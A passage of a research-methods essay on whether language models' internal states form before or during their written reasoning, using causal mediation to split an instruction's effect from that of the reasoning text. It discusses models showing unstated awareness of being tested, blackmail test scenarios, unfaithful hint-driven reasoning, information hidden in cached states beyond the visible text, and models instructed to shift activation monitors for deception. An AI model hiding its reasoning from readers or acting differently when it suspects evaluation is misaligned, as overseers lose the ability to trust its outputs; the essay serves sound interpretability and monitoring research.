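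Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, meaning signs that the model believes it is being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check the descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the share of transcripts counted as aware was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

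No one can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues validated the measure indirectly. They made three changes that should make a belief in being tested more or less likely:

1. They compared evaluations with transcripts from real use, where awareness was much rarer.
2. They steered the activations towards or away from a direction for "this is a test". On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose and fell accordingly.
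3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences were within noise.

The measure moved as predicted even where the text showed almost no awareness. But it is only a relative measure, because the threshold of one description in 50 is arbitrary and the descriptions often include false details. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the awareness the model openly expressed. The randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the relevant short passage, and descriptions of tokens right beside it didn't mention a test either.

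In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld object that all three changes would also affect a state that represents an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark. The objection has some force, because one of the descriptions counted as showing awareness contained only a statement that the text was consistent with the SWE-bench task format, and a model can recognise a format without concluding that it is being tested.

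Better autoencoders may not help with every question of this kind. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the autoencoders helped on most tasks but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin found some of this information in the same model, perhaps because a probe trained on labelled cases can use weak signals that a general description leaves out.

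The sampled tokens came from the model's responses, so these results establish that the awareness is missing from the text, but not that it came before the text. In the blackmail test, the model might write about how conveniently the compromising information turned up, which could strengthen its suspicion without mentioning a test. Descriptions taken at the last prompt token would show how suspicious the model was before it began writing.

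Another case in the paper comes closer to testing whether the internal change comes first. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages.

### Three patterns

The readings before, during and after a chain can form three broad patterns:

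| Pattern | Before the chain | During the chain | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes with the state already formed | Close to the final reading | Little change | The result stays the same without the chain |
| The state builds up as the model writes | No better than a prediction from the text of the prompt | Rises along with the relevant steps | The result changes without the chain |
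| State and text change in turn | Partly formed | Shifts before some passages and after others | Altering the state changes the later text, and altering the text changes the later state |

The easy MMLU questions mostly fit the first pattern, and GPQA fits the second for DeepSeek-R1. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes another clear case of the second, in a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Through most of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision little better than the text did, but after the reasoning their AUC was 0.976. When a model made the same kind of decision with thinking switched off, the AUC was already 0.997 at the end of the prompt. A low AUC before the reasoning therefore doesn't prove that this kind of decision needs written reasoning, because the decision may just form later when thinking is switched on.

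One model can show both patterns. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compares signals of two errors in Qwen3 models. For unnecessary tool calls, a detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1) rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning in Qwen3-4B. For calls the model should have made but didn't, average precision was already between 0.81 and 0.93 at the end of the prompt, across model sizes. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because average precision depends on how common an error is, but the first rose much more than the second.

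There is less evidence for the third pattern. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, about the output of a line of Python, the probe became 90% confident in the answer that is correct for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and the written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. More generally, passages in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden insight were about half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout as in other chains.

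The internal change did not consistently come before or after the written reasoning. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the jumps. These results also changed a lot with the window length and the threshold for counting a jump, so they don't establish a direction of influence.

Detecting a state early with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. A better test is to change the state at one early point and leave everything else alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6 as it was about to write the second line of a couplet. A description of the activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, worked out the corresponding change in the activation, and added it at the line break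 only. When the change was strong enough, the line no longer ended on "rabbit", and about half the time it ended as intended. The same intervention on the last token before a chain of reasoning would show whether an early state shapes what the model writes next.

### Applying the test to instructed changes

None of these models was asked to change its activations, so applying the results to instructed control is an inference. Difficulty probably matters there too. An instruction to think about bread supplies the concept, much as an easy question calls for a fact the model already knows, and most models respond to it strongly without any reasoning, so the state is likely to be in place early. When a model is given an unexplained score to raise, it first has to work out what raises it, so any change is more likely to build up during the reasoning.

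The prompt contains the word "bread", so a reading on its last token needs the same comparison with "do not think about bread" as the copied sentence did. Studies of answers mostly avoid this problem. The experimenter also wants to know about the effect on the bus sentence, which comes after the reasoning, rather than on the last prompt token.

A method based on forced answering could get around this, though it is still only a proposal. The experimenter could stop the reasoning after zero sentences, then one, then two and so on, each time closing the reasoning channel and prefilling the bus sentence. The bread readout would then measure the state after each amount of reasoning, always on the same words. An abrupt cut may disturb the model, as Boppana and colleagues suspect it did in their smaller models, so the first reading might be too low.

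Suppose the readout on the bus sentence is 4 points above normal with no reasoning and 6 above after the full chain (these numbers are invented). The chain can't explain the 4 points in the first run. In the second run, it may explain the additional 2, and it might also have replaced part of the original 4. The experimenter can't tell from the order of events how much the instruction still contributes once the chain is there. To find out, they would have to put the same chain after different instructions.

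## Separating the effect of an instruction from the effect of the reasoning text

An instruction to raise a readout can affect the copied sentence directly or through the reasoning the model writes, and the final readout does not separate the two. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes the same problem in medicine. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To learn what the drug does by itself, doctors would have to treat patients while keeping their aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug. Causal mediation analysis is a method for separating direct effects from those that pass through a mediator, which is aspirin in Pearl's example and the written reasoning here.

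### Putting each chain after both instructions

Let z be the instruction, with 1 for "raise" and 0 for "lower". Let R(z) be a chain the model writes under that instruction, and let Y(z, r) be the readout on a fixed sentence when the context contains instruction z and chain r. Then

total effect = Y(1, R(1)) − Y(0, R(0))

direct effect = Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))

mediated effect = Y(1, R(1)) − Y(1, R(0))

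The total effect is the difference in activation between letting the model reason under "raise" and letting it reason under "lower". The direct effect is the change in activation when the instruction switches from "lower" to "raise" but the chain stays as the model wrote it under "lower". The mediated effect is the further change when a chain written under "raise" replaces that one. Each effect is an average over many chains, because the model writes a different chain each time it is sampled.

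An ordinary experiment yields only Y(1, R(1)) and Y(0, R(0)). The mixed case, Y(1, R(0)), combines the instruction from one condition with the reasoning text from the other. Nobody can observe the equivalent in people. Pearl explains that once doctors have treated a patient to see how much aspirin the patient takes, they can no longer observe that patient untreated.

An experimenter can restart a language model from the same state as often as necessary, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models. When they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. They then measured how much of such changes passed through particular neurons and attention heads.

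When the mediator is a chain of tokens, the experimenter needs only teacher forcing:

1. Sample many chains under each instruction and save their tokens.
2. Place every chain after both instructions, in the reasoning channel where the model would have written it.
3. Add the fixed sentence and record the readout on it.

The matched combinations should go through the same procedure as the mixed ones, so that rounding affects all four alike. Because written and pasted text are equivalent, a mixed combination gives the activations the model would have had if it had written that chain under the other instruction. The model might almost never do so, but it could reach these activations by ordinary sampling.

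The direct effect is easier to measure precisely than the mediated effect because the same chain appears under both instructions, so its peculiarities largely cancel when one measurement is subtracted from the other. Measuring the mediated effect requires comparing different chains, and one may mention bread ten times while another mentions it twice.

The copying experiments described earlier also measure a direct effect, but a controlled rather than a natural one, because copying with no reasoning sets the mediator to "no chain". Pearl calls a direct effect controlled when the experimenter sets the mediator to a chosen level, and natural when the mediator stays at the level it would have had anyway.

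The effect of an instruction can differ from the effect of the reasoning text, because a long chain of reasoning may weaken what the prompt contributes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), GPT-OSS 20B moved through a grid of cells. Probes of its activations identified its location with 34.8% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 13.1% at the end of the reasoning. An experimenter therefore can't find what the chain added by subtracting an instruction's effect without reasoning from its effect with reasoning.

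### Why the size of each part depends on the order

In this invented example, the four average readouts are:

| | Chain written under "lower" | Chain written under "raise" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt: "lower" | 50 | 56 |
| Instruction in the prompt: "raise" | 51 | 58 |

The total effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. By the definitions above, the direct effect is 51 − 50 = 1 point and the mediated effect is 58 − 51 = 7. Changing the chain first and the instruction second instead gives 56 − 50 = 6 points for the chain and 58 − 56 = 2 for the instruction.

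Neither calculation is wrong. The results differ because the instruction and the chain interact. The "raise" instruction adds 1 point when the chain comes from the "lower" condition and 2 points when it comes from the "raise" condition. The interaction is the difference between these:

58 − 51 − 56 + 50 = 1

An interaction like this is plausible. Lindsey suggested that an instruction to think about something may lead attention heads to retrieve more information about it from the context. If so, the same instruction would have a larger effect when the chain of thought is full of references to loaves and ovens, because the heads would have more to retrieve.

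In the terminology of *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025), the direct effect of 1 is "pure" and the direct effect of 2 is "total", while the indirect effect of 6 is pure and the indirect effect of 7 is total. Pearl's definitions give the pure version of both, so here they would yield 1 and 6, which add up to one point less than the full effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) mentions other decompositions that account for the interaction. Counting the interaction separately gives a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 6 and an interaction of 1.

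In extreme cases, the choice of order determines whether the mediated effect is the whole effect or zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero for this patient, even though the treatment cures them. The definitions used here would credit the whole cure to the aspirin, which is the mediator, because they add the interaction to the mediated effect. A large mediated effect therefore doesn't show that the chain would have worked without the instruction. Testing that requires measuring Y(0, R(1)).

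The instruction's direct effect and its effect through the reasoning text can also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. An instruction not to think about bread could similarly lower the readout directly but raise it by leading the model to write "I must not think about bread" in its reasoning. The total effect might then be close to zero because the two effects cancel.

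Vig and colleagues found that the total effect in their models was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the models are not linear. They studied neurons and single sentences, so their result is only weak evidence that interactions will be small for long chains of reasoning. It is safest to publish all four averages so that readers can compute whichever split they prefer.

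The direct and mediated effects add up to the total by definition, so the fact that they do is no evidence that an experiment is sound. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which splits the effects of an AI agent's successive steps, withdrew a check of this kind from an earlier version because it tested only whether the computer subtracted correctly. The paper replaced it with a planted example in which theory required exactly half of the effect to be mediated. For activations, an experimenter could add a small bread vector on the copied sentence whenever the prompt contains "raise". The direct effect should then increase by a known amount, and the mediated effect should hardly change.

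### Two routes within the direct effect

The direct effect can reach the sentence by two routes. While copying, the model can attend to the instruction in the prompt or to the reasoning tokens, whose cached states differ after "raise" and "lower" even when the text is the same.

The experimenter can separate the routes by exchanging cached states. They run one chain r after each instruction, save both sets of states, and combine the prompt's states from one run with the chain's states from the other. Let Y(a, b; r) be the readout when the prompt's states come from instruction a and the chain's states come from instruction b. Then

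effect through the prompt = Y(1, 0; r) − Y(0, 0; r)

effect through altered states = Y(1, 1; r) − Y(1, 0; r)

These add up to the direct effect for that chain, and the order again matters. Pearl calls such quantities path-specific effects and shows that some cannot be estimated from data about people, even under favourable assumptions. In a model, however, the experimenter can switch off a path by building the mixed set of states.

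The result would matter for monitoring. If most of the instruction's direct effect came through altered states at the reasoning tokens, a reader would not see it, because the text would look the same under either instruction.

*MEMENTO* (2026) gives evidence that cached states can carry information the words lack. It describes models that replace blocks of their text with short notes. The experimenters inserted a passcode and trained probes on the cached states of a note whose words were unrelated to the passcode. The probes recovered the digits with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. The result doesn't show whether the model used the digits.

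*Reading Between the Dots* does show that models use such states, though at filler tokens rather than in written reasoning. The experimenters gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by 100 dots. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and moved the cached states at the dots from one question to the other. The tokens at those positions were identical, so only the states changed. The answer to the other question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

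The same experiment shows why exchanging states needs a control. With systems of equations in place of facts, the exchange changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changes just spoiled the answer. No text could produce such a mixed set of states, and the model may process it badly. A control would exchange states between two instructions that both ask the model to raise the readout but are worded differently. If the readout changes, the cause is probably the exchange itself or the wording, not the difference between raising and lowering.

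The two instructions should have the same number of tokens, because in most current models a key depends on the token's position. The experimenter must also decide whether the markers between the prompt and the reasoning belong to the prompt or to the chain. This choice could matter, because *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that for behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning, the positions that carried the behaviour were the system prompt, the chat-template markers and the last prompt token. Exchanging the markers' states separately would show how much the result depends on them.

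*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* and its follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), move a single hidden state into a run without reasoning. This method would not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reasoning text, because it puts the state somewhere it would not otherwise occur and removes the chain of thought around it.

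### Experiments that replace or move reasoning

Most experiments that alter a model's chain of thought have measured the effect on its answers, not its activations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the early ones. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues corrupted a model's reasoning, or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. Such tests show whether an answer depends on the chain of thought, but not how much of an instruction's effect passes through it, because the instruction stays the same throughout and the replacement text is not what the model would have written under a different instruction.

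Zaman and Srivastava came much closer to fully separating the two effects. They used a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", instead of an instruction, and the probability of the hinted answer instead of a readout. They ran the model with and without the hint, swapped the reasoning chains between the two conditions, and considered only chains that did not appear to mention the hint. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and on three sets of questions, chains written under the professor hint raised the probability of the hinted answer even when the hint was removed.

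The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was a metadata tag that gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right option in the examples. In the larger reasoning model Qwen3-32B, however, the chains of thought written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect of instructions about activations may vary too, and be larger when the prompt names bread than when the model has to work out what raises a score.

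These results have two weaknesses. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the chains probably did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava also measured both effects from the same starting point, the run without a hint, so any interaction between hint and chain is missing from both.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, moved chains only from a prompt with a hint to a prompt without one. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, placed the text up to that point after the question without the hint, and had the model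 complete each truncated chain 100 times.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual, so the hint had evidently influenced many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when given a hint. The same procedure would also work for activations. If the bread readout rose a little with each added sentence, no single remark about bread would explain the mediated effect.

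Okcu and colleagues tested a sharper conflict by combining the prompt for one move in the grid with reasoning about a different move, then forcing the model to choose a direction. The choice followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing activations during the reasoning gave the experimenters little control over the choice. For actions of this kind, the reasoning text seems to outweigh the prompt. A readout might behave differently, since a model that has just written "so I should go left" can choose a direction simply by repeating it.

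No published study appears to have fully separated the two effects for activation control. Ji-An and colleagues noted that a model's own words might support its control, but they did not swap the words between conditions. Baldelli and colleagues came closest. In their experiment, models reasoned before a fixed sentence under instructions to raise or lower a monitor's score. Each chain of reasoning stayed paired with the instruction that produced it, so the experiment measures only the total effect. No model showed a lasting total effect in the instructed direction. The effects of the instruction and the reasoning text may both have been close to zero, or they may have cancelled out.

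Their sessions also had several turns, which makes the two effects harder to separate. The chain at one turn changes the readout, the readout determines the score shown to the model, and the score influences the next chain. Swapping the chains but not the scores would give the model reasoning about scores that are not in its context. Starting with one turn and a named concept would be simpler.

### When the chain contradicts the prompt

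A chain that begins "I should keep this score as low as possible" contradicts an instruction to raise it. The contradiction itself might shift the readout, in which case the mixed cases would contain an effect that neither matched case has.

If the contradiction has the same effect on both mixed readouts, averaging the two orders cancels that effect. Suppose that in the invented example it lowers both by 2 points, from 51 to 49 and from 56 to 54. The direct effect then changes from 1 to −1 in one order and from 2 to 4 in the other, but its average stays at 1.5. The average mediated effect also stays at 6.5, while the interaction grows from 1 to 5. A large interaction is therefore a reason to check for a reaction to the mismatch before concluding that the instruction and the chain reinforce each other. Averaging is only a partial remedy because the contradiction may not affect both mixed cases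 equally.

Inserted text can be out of place even if it contradicts nothing. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail, to see whether expressions of doubt or ethical concern would stop them. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other reasoning chains had little effect on the decision. The researchers also resampled the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail completely. Testing only handwritten sentences would therefore have underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

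This is less of a problem for a whole chain than for one inserted sentence. The sentences of a transplanted chain follow naturally from one another, and only the instruction before them doesn't fit. In the blackmail experiment, the model also kept writing after the inserted sentence, so it could ignore or overrule it. The model cannot write a correction when the experimenter supplies both the whole chain and the sentence after it.

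The experimenter can also measure how badly a chain fits an instruction. Teacher forcing gives the model's probability for each token, so the experimenter can compare the same chain's average log-probability under the two instructions. If the direct effect is about the same for chains that fit both instructions as for chains that fit only one, the mismatch between chain and instruction is probably not causing the effect. But chains that fit both are likely to contain little about the target, so they would give a poor estimate of the size of the mediated effect.

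### Chains that repeat their instruction

Reasoning models often restate the task, as in "Okay, the user wants me to think about bread." If the experimenter puts this chain after "do not think about bread", the context contains both instructions, and the readout may rise because the model follows the instruction in the chain. Under the formulas, this rise is part of the mediated effect, which is correct in one sense, since the model wrote the words. But the finding would be more interesting if the model had worked out something in its reasoning that the prompt did not contain.

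To tell these apart, the experimenter can change only the restatement in the chain, replacing "wants me to think about bread" with the opposite wording, and measure how far the readout moves. If most of the mediated effect disappears, the chain had affected the readout mainly by repeating the prompt. The edit may make the chain contradict itself, so the edited chain needs the same checks as any other out-of-place text.

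Another way is to use only chains that never state the instruction, as Zaman and Srivastava tried to do with hints. Such chains may be rare and may differ from typical ones in other ways, so the result would apply only to them. Deleting the restatement and letting the model continue is not enough either. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate a removed idea later, and they had to resample repeatedly to keep some ideas out of the chain.

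## Comparing reasoning and no-reasoning conditions fairly

Swapping chains between instructions shows how much of an effect comes from the instruction and how much from the chain, once a model has reasoned. To find out whether the reasoning helped, an experimenter also has to run the model without it. The two conditions should differ only in the reasoning, but letting a model reason also makes the text longer, adds noise and can change what the readout responds to.

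### The same sentences with and without a chain of thought

Baldelli and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They repeated their feedback sessions with activation monitors as the readouts, without reasoning in Experiment 3 and with it in Experiment 4. They used eight models that can write a chain of thought before answering: two from the Gemma 4 family, five from the Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 families, and GPT-OSS-20B.

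Each model has six monitors, one each for false statements, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. Each monitor is a classifier that reads the model's activations on a sentence and scores it from 0 to 100. On sentences from a source not used in training, the monitors' AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 and was lowest for deception.

The monitor already gave each fixed sentence a score of at least 40. In Experiment 3, the experimenters prefilled the same sentence at each of 20 turns and showed the model the sentence's score. In Experiment 4, the model first wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning at each of ten turns. The experimenters then teacher-forced the sentence and scored only the sentence's tokens. They measured control by the objective difference, which compares "raise" with "lower" after correcting both for sessions with random scores.

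Without reasoning, only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, of about one point from turn 6 on. This difference came from the sessions where the prompt did not explain the score. Real feedback raised the score under both instructions, but more so when the model was supposed to raise it. Three other models had negative differences of up to a point. No model lowered its average score across the monitors when asked to.

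With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B had a positive difference of up to 5 points in turns 2 to 5, but a negative one from turn 7 on. Most of the other models had negative differences, down to −5 points. The confidence intervals were several points wide, and no model had a positive difference that lasted.

An experiment with intervals several points wide would probably miss a one-point effect even if reasoning left it unchanged, so a non-significant result with reasoning does not show that reasoning removed the small amount of control that Qwen3.5-27B had. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, people very commonly make the mistake of inferring that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. To show that reasoning changed the effect, one has to estimate the difference between the two effects and compute an interval for it.

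One more result suggests control, but it could be due to chance. On the truthfulness monitor alone, when the prompt did not explain the score, the difference for Qwen3.5-27B was significantly positive from turn 2 on. Eight models, six monitors and two kinds of prompt give 96 such curves, and even with no control at all, two or three of them would be significantly above zero at any given turn. A curve that starts high by chance can also stay high, because each turn builds on the ones before. Baldelli and colleagues saw large effects in both directions on single monitors and don't interpret them as control.

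### What else differed between the two experiments

| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each sentence | none | up to 2,048 tokens |
| Turns | 20 | 10 |
| What stays in the context | earlier sentences and scores | earlier sentences, scores and chains |
| Do the instructions quote the fixed sentence? | no | yes |
| Precision | enough to detect about one point | intervals several points wide |

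Turns with the same number aren't comparable across the two experiments. At turn 7 of Experiment 3, the context contains six short sentences and six scores. At turn 7 of Experiment 4, it typically also contains about 2,000 tokens of Qwen3.5-27B's earlier reasoning. The reversal from positive to negative could therefore come from the accumulated text, or from noise, rather than from the model's reasoning at that turn.

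The models also reasoned very different amounts:

| Model | Median chain length in tokens | Chains finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,047 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 372 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 306 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 201 | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 127 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87 | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 85 | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 98.3% |

Twenty tokens is about one sentence, so for GPT-OSS-20B the experiment hardly tests reasoning. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's chains, by contrast, were cut off before the reasoning was finished, so the fixed sentence followed an unfinished passage. An average over the eight models would mix these cases.

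The drift of tens of points described earlier is much larger than the effects under study, and the objective difference removes only the drift that is the same in every condition. Reasoning adds further noise because a different score also changes what the model writes next.

Experiment 4 tests whether reasoning helps a model learn from feedback, not whether it helps a model follow an instruction such as "think about bread". At turn 1 the model has not yet seen a score, so real and random sessions are the same and the measured effect is zero by construction. At later turns, the correction removes any effect the instruction has without feedback. If a model read "lower the score", reasoned about it and immediately lowered the score by 10 points in every session, the objective difference would be zero.

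### Why the low scores of GPT-OSS don't settle it

The other result people might cite comes from the copying benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues, where GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest overall scores of the 25 models, at 0.072 and 0.059. Both models were run at low reasoning effort and wrote in their analysis channel before they copied the sentence, but the benchmark measured only the copy in the final channel. The instruction to think about a concept raised its readout by only 0.83 and 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 1.38 for the next lowest model.

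If anything, one would expect a model that has just written about bread to have a higher bread readout. The low scores could mean that reasoning interferes with control, but they could also have several other causes:

- **Little reasoning.** At low effort, the models may have written almost nothing about the concept.
- **Training.** GPT-OSS differs from the other models in its training data and methods, whether or not it reasons on a given trial.
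- **Number format.** Its weights use a 4-bit format, while nearly all the other models ran with 16-bit weights.
- **The concept direction.** At the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread", which supplies the direction, most models are about to write about bread. GPT-OSS may only be about to write a channel label, so its direction may capture less of the concept.
- **A larger denominator.** If GPT-OSS reasons differently about each sentence, the variation between sentences grows, and dividing by it makes the measured effect smaller.

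The last explanation can't fully account for the result, because the two models also did worst at putting four requested intensities in order, and that measure has no such denominator. But varied reasoning would also add noise to the ordering.

Comparing GPT-OSS with Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-scoring model, changes all of these factors at once. Adding more models doesn't help much if reasoning models also tend to be newer and trained differently. Qwen 3.6 27B had the third-lowest score, 0.136, and its confidence interval overlaps GPT-OSS 20B's, though Kowalski and colleagues mention an analysis channel only for the GPT-OSS models. A more informative experiment would keep GPT-OSS and its concept directions fixed and vary only the length of the analysis channel, starting from empty.

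### Turning reasoning on and off in one model

The remedy is to use the same model weights in both conditions. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this with three Claude models and Qwen3 32B in a study of how language models judge sources. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave slightly more weight to sources with a plausible methodology, while Qwen3 32B gave less weight to sources with a minimal presentation. Averaging over models could hide such differences, so it is better to report the effect for each model separately.

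Models sometimes reason even with thinking disabled. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, looked for explicit inference steps in the visible text before an answer. In this mode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote such steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. A strict request for the answer alone worked in only about 40% of open-ended responses across five models, and it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) finds that Qwen3 models sometimes leave the reasoning block empty and then reason in the reply.

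Copying should cause less trouble than answering questions. Lei and colleagues found that models give a bare answer more readily when the possible answers are in the prompt, and a sentence to be copied is there word for word. The experimenter can also prevent the model from writing anything else by prefilling the sentence directly after the reasoning block.

The "on" condition also needs checking, because a model set to reason may not always do so. In the tests in *The Price of Thinking* (2026), 141 of 150 calls to a Claude Sonnet model set to high effort reported reasoning tokens. On the same model, 140 of 150 did when the setting was left out, but the default differs between models. An experimenter should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens on every trial rather than rely on the name of the setting.

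### What to put before the sentence

Even with one model, the reasoning and no-reasoning conditions differ in more than reasoning. A reasoning chain adds length, fluent text, mentions of the concept (such as bread), and perhaps something the model worked out. The protocol proposed below separates these by varying the text between the instruction and the fixed sentence. It needs an open-weight model that can run with and without reasoning, such as one from the Qwen3 family. The simplest version has one turn, a named concept and no feedback.

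| Text before the sentence | Compare it with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning block | (starting point) | |
| Filler with as many tokens as the model's own chain | Empty block | Extra length and room to compute |
| Chain about an unrelated topic | Filler | Ordinary reasoning text, whatever its topic |
| Chain about bread, written without any instruction to control activations | Unrelated chain | Text about the concept |
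| Another model's chain, written under the same instruction | Chain about bread | Reasoning about the task |
| The model's own chain | Another model's chain | Anything that this model in particular contributes |
| Own chain without the concept words | Own chain | The concept words themselves |
| Own chain, deleted before the sentence | Empty block | Anything that survives the deletion |

Starting from an empty block, and not from no block at all, keeps the markers around the reasoning the same in every condition.

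On each trial, the filler should be as long as the model's own reasoning chain, so that the sentence appears at the same position in both conditions. Using two or three kinds of filler, such as dots and numbers, would show whether the choice matters.

The chain about bread is probably the most important control. The experimenter can get one by asking the same model an ordinary question about baking and saving its reasoning. This chain should be about as long as the chain being tested and mention bread about as often and at similar distances from the end. If it raises the readout as much, the chain being tested has no more effect than ordinary text about baking would.

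Giving the model another model's chain tests whether it uses information that only it could have, as the outside writers do in the free-writing experiment. Here too, the comparison is fair only if the other model is of similar ability, and it is best to use several other models. Because models split text into tokens differently, the chain has to be tokenized with the tested model's tokenizer.

Removing the concept words is harder, because deleting "bread" leaves "loaf" and "oven", and any deletion makes the text read oddly. A fair comparison requires deleting the same number of other words from another copy of the chain. If only the deletion of concept words lowers the readout, the oddness of the text is not the cause.

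In a single turn, deleting the chain leaves the same tokens as the empty block, so the readout should be the same apart from rounding. A difference would indicate a mistake, such as uncleared cached states. Deletion is more informative in sessions with several turns, where a conclusion from the deleted chain can remain in a reply that the model wrote freely.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies changes in how models tend to behave, and it recommends two further checks that would also work well here. A null test compares two samples from the same condition, where the true difference is zero. Here, the samples could be two sets of chains that the model wrote under the same instruction. A positive control uses a condition with a known effect, such as a chain that only repeats the word "bread". If the readout doesn't respond to that condition,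 a null result elsewhere is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

### Subtracting twice

Let Y(z, c) be the average readout on the fixed sentence under instruction z with text c before it. The effect of the instruction in that condition is

D(c) = Y(raise, c) − Y(lower, c)

and the gain from reasoning is the difference between two such differences:

gain = D(own chain) − D(empty block)

Here is an invented example:

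| | "Raise" | "Lower" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Own chain | 66 | 64 | 2 |

With reasoning, the readout goes up by 12 points when the model is supposed to raise it and by 14 points when the model is supposed to lower it. The gain is 2 − 4 = −2 points, so the model followed the instruction slightly less well with reasoning than without. This could happen if the model mentions bread in its reasoning under either instruction. Someone who looked only at the "raise" column might conclude that reasoning greatly improves control.

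The chain about bread is the same text under both instructions, so its general effect on the readout cancels out in the double subtraction D. To measure that effect, the experimenter has to compare Y(raise, chain about bread) directly with Y(raise, unrelated chain).

Combining the two gives a demanding benchmark for the model's own reasoning. The experimenter puts a chain about bread after "raise" and an unrelated chain after "lower", then measures the difference in the readout. If D(own chain) is no larger than this difference, anyone could have matched the model by picking one text about bread and one about something else.

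In a feedback experiment, the objective difference replaces D. It includes a correction for random scores in each condition, so the gain depends on eight averages instead of four, and each adds noise.

### Keep the trials that fail

Reasoning gives a trial more ways to fail. The model may run out of tokens, refuse the task or copy the sentence wrongly. Leaving out failed trials can bias the comparison, because those trials may not be typical.

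Suppose the instruction raises the readout by 8 points on 20 of 100 trials and by 3 points on the other 80, for an average of 4. If those 20 are also the trials where the model mistakenly writes "bread" into the copy, excluding them lowers the average to 3. The same model would then seem to have less control in whichever condition produced more of these mistakes.

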